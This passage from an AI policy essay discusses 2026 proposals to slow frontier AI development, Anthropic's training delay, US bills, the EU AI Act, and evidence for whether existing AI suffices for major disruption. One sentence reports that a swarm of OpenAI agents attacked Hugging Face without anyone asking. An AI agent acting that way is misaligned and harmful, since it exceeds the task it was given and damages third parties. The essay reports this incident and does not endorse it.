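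The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, favours an eventual worldwide halt. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares a halt with three other scenarios. It rates the risk of war, misuse or losing control of AI under a halt as low, but the risk of bad "lock-in", such as a lasting global dictatorship, as medium. MIRI also counts slower social disruption as an advantage of a halt, but this advantage would be smaller if existing AI could already cause that disruption.

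### The 2026 proposals to slow development

The best-known proposals of 2026 were about building new models more slowly. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter dated July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted society to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

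In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower improvement in AI. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He said slowing down did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers used that time to make their models safer.

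*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external audits.

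On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law that would include "speed limits" on AI improving itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, acting on its own, delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company finished such a model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this work for about 16% of the time, and a 60-day wait for about 67%.

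Anthropic's pause was only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time. OpenAI responded to Amodei's essay a few hours later by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress were discussing three serious bills by early December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. The White House had also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and would take control in January, but AP expected them to face resistance from Trump and struggle to legislate as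 fast as AI was changing.

These proposals would do little about the dangers of existing AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But if society takes ten years to adapt to existing AI, six weeks is about 1% of that time, and Anthropic can keep selling its current models during the delay.

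Slowing only American companies would also leave Chinese ones free to reach the level of today's American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. This suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, but also that other suppliers would offer models like today's fairly soon.

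This doesn't make the proposals mistaken, since their main purpose is to keep future models under control. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, "leaving the economic and social impacts". The sufficiency hypothesis is about those impacts, so anyone who accepts it needs other policies as well.

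### Rules on use and rules on development

Most of the new American proposals regulate developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that one of the three bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as did a failed bill in Utah. Training a facial-recognition program takes a tiny fraction of that, so these rules wouldn't cover much of the narrow AI that worried Dafoe.

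Much of the European Union's AI Act regulates what people do with AI, though it also has rules for developers of general-purpose models. It bans some uses, including most live facial recognition by police in public places. It classes others as high-risk, such as choosing whom to hire, marking exams, deciding who gets credit and helping to judge asylum claims. Companies that sell AI for these purposes have to assess the risks, test the system's accuracy and document how it works. Employers that use such a system have to appoint competent people to oversee it, keep the system's records and tell staff about it. None of these duties depends on how much computing power it took to train the model.

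Most of the duties for high-risk AI would have applied from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards weren't ready. According to The National Law Review, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. This gives employers 16 more months to build existing AI into hiring and management before the rules apply.

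An exemption in the Act matters even more under the strict version of the hypothesis. As passed in 2024, the Act exempted high-risk systems that were already on the market when the duties began, unless their makers significantly changed the design, but systems intended for public authorities had until August 2030 to comply. While AI keeps improving, companies have reason to redesign their products, and a significant redesign would end the exemption. If progress stopped, a company could leave its hiring software unchanged and might stay exempt indefinitely.

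The Act also leaves out much of what Dafoe feared. It doesn't apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes, and it doesn't try to limit job losses. It regulates how employers use AI to choose among applicants, but doesn't stop them from replacing a whole department with AI agents. Labour law, welfare systems and competition law have to deal with the results.

Liability law already covers some uses of existing AI. If a company carelessly lets an AI agent send its customers' money to the wrong people, the customers can probably sue. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that complying with AI laws should not protect companies from such claims, and agrees with him. But workers can't sue over a general fall in wages, and a court ruling can't restore a country's confidence in its nuclear deterrent.

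American states may act sooner than Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and that many candidates had promised to address data centres and digital surveillance. State legislatures can regulate how police and employers use AI even if they can't control how companies train it. None of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

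### Should governments focus on future systems instead?

Attention to existing AI could distract governments from greater dangers. MIRI thinks AI development is heading for catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction. If MIRI is right, a parliament would be badly misjudging its priorities by spending a year debating hiring software.

There may also be very little time to prepare. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argues that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It estimates that the number of AI workers developers can run grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold and models become ten times as efficient. If AI's research effort equalled that of all human researchers and this growth continued, it would be 25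 times as great a year later and 625 times after two years, so laws passed at the usual speed would come far too late.

These are good reasons for specialists in extreme risks to concentrate on future systems, and many already do. *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's literature, defines the field as covering both existing and future AI, but includes work on today's systems mainly for possible lessons about later ones.

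The objection is much weaker for a whole government. Labour ministries, competition authorities and police regulators have staff who couldn't design controls on training but could prepare for existing AI. Dafoe's idea of a portfolio of policies fits this division of labour. Some of Forethought's own recommendations would also help with existing AI, such as ensuring that many parties have access to leading models and building AI tools to help people make collective decisions.

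Neglecting existing AI could also make later systems harder to control. A government that already watched its citizens closely would be better placed to misuse more powerful AI. AI companies gain political influence as they earn more from existing models, and Barnett lists that influence among the things that could stop governments from restraining AI.

Legislators have limited time, though. If the US Congress could pass only one major AI bill in 2027, there would be a strong case for using it to control AI training, because governments can often change welfare or policing through existing programmes and state laws. But legislators who passed such a bill might wrongly believe they had dealt with AI.

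### Rules that go out of date

Rules for today's systems could be obsolete before they take effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The EU's experience supports this concern. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models.

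Rules on AI development often become outdated faster than rules on its use. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would, after three years, take about 4 × 10^24 at the slow rate and 5 × 10^20 at the fast one. A regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. A rule against secretly identifying people at a protest, by contrast, applies to whatever software the police use.

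Some rules on how AI is used also go out of date. Requiring a person to approve each decision makes sense when a model makes a few dozen a day, but not when an agent makes thousands and the person just clicks "yes". Legislators could instead require a low rate of serious errors and a quick way to appeal, and let companies decide how to meet those requirements.

### Delayed benefits and the case for faster adoption

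Precaution can delay benefits. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. The economic loss from delaying existing AI is easier to estimate. If existing AI would eventually raise output by 15%, a rule that delayed its entire spread by one year would cause a total loss over time of 15% of one year's output. If the rule delayed only a tenth of the benefits, the loss would be 1.5%. That loss may be justified if the rule prevents mass surveillance, but not if it only adds paperwork that protects nobody.

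Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the sufficiency hypothesis. They argue that if existing AI could do much more than it does, governments should help people use it sooner. OpenAI makes this argument to governments, and it has some merit. Hospitals could find flaws in their software, tax offices could answer questions faster, and a country that adopted AI early might gain on its rivals. Forethought also wants governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI, so that officials can keep up with later changes.

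But a general subsidy would encourage the wrong uses. Suppose a company pays a person $95 for work that an agent could do for $100. The company has no reason to switch. If the government paid $10 towards the agent, the company would switch and save $5, taxpayers would lose $10, and the worker would lose the $95 job. The same work would cost the country $5 more. AI that does the work for $20 needs no subsidy, though companies might need help to reorganise around it.

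Faster adoption is also harder to reverse. Governments could reasonably encourage AI in tasks where people can easily check and correct the results, such as drafting letters or finding software flaws. They should adopt it more slowly in policing, weapons and benefit payments, where mistakes do more harm and the people affected may have little power to object.

### Signs that would change the odds

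Better evidence would help governments choose between these policies. The number of people using AI is a weak sign, because it would probably keep rising whether or not the hypothesis were true. These are more informative:

| Sign | More confidence if | Less confidence if | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a model that hasn't changed | Users get more finished work from it every year | Gains stop after the first year | Universities, using open-weight models |
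| Working time saved, after checking | It approaches 18% of all paid hours | It stays near 1% | National statistics offices |
| Labour share | It falls most in industries that use AI most | It shows no link with AI use | Statistics offices and tax authorities |
| Police or soldiers refusing orders | Rulers with AI survive refusals that topple others | AI makes no difference | Political scientists |
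| Nuclear forces | Governments raise alert levels mainly for fear of AI tracking | They keep the same forces and plans | Defence ministries and arms-control researchers |
| Known software flaws awaiting repair | The backlog and the damage from attacks keep growing | Defenders clear the backlog | Cybersecurity agencies |

Studying an unchanged model is the closest anyone can get to observing a world without further AI progress. Researchers could install one open-weight model in a hundred companies and help half of them, chosen at random, to redesign their work around it. They would then measure finished work each year for five years, accounting for the time people spent checking it. If companies produced 10% more after one year and 30% more after five, that would show that existing AI had unused ability people could learn to exploit. If the gain stayed at 10%, the case for radical change in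 wealth would be much weaker.

How much a sign should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 30% chance should raise that to about 46% after seeing a result that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to about 63%. A fall in the labour share should count for less, because trade, taxes and the business cycle can also cause one.

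AI companies hold some of the best evidence, including data on which tasks customers hand over entirely to AI and how often agents fail. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic, and the auditors that other developers have to hire, will mostly examine the safety of new models. Governments could also ask them to publish yearly figures on how customers use older models.
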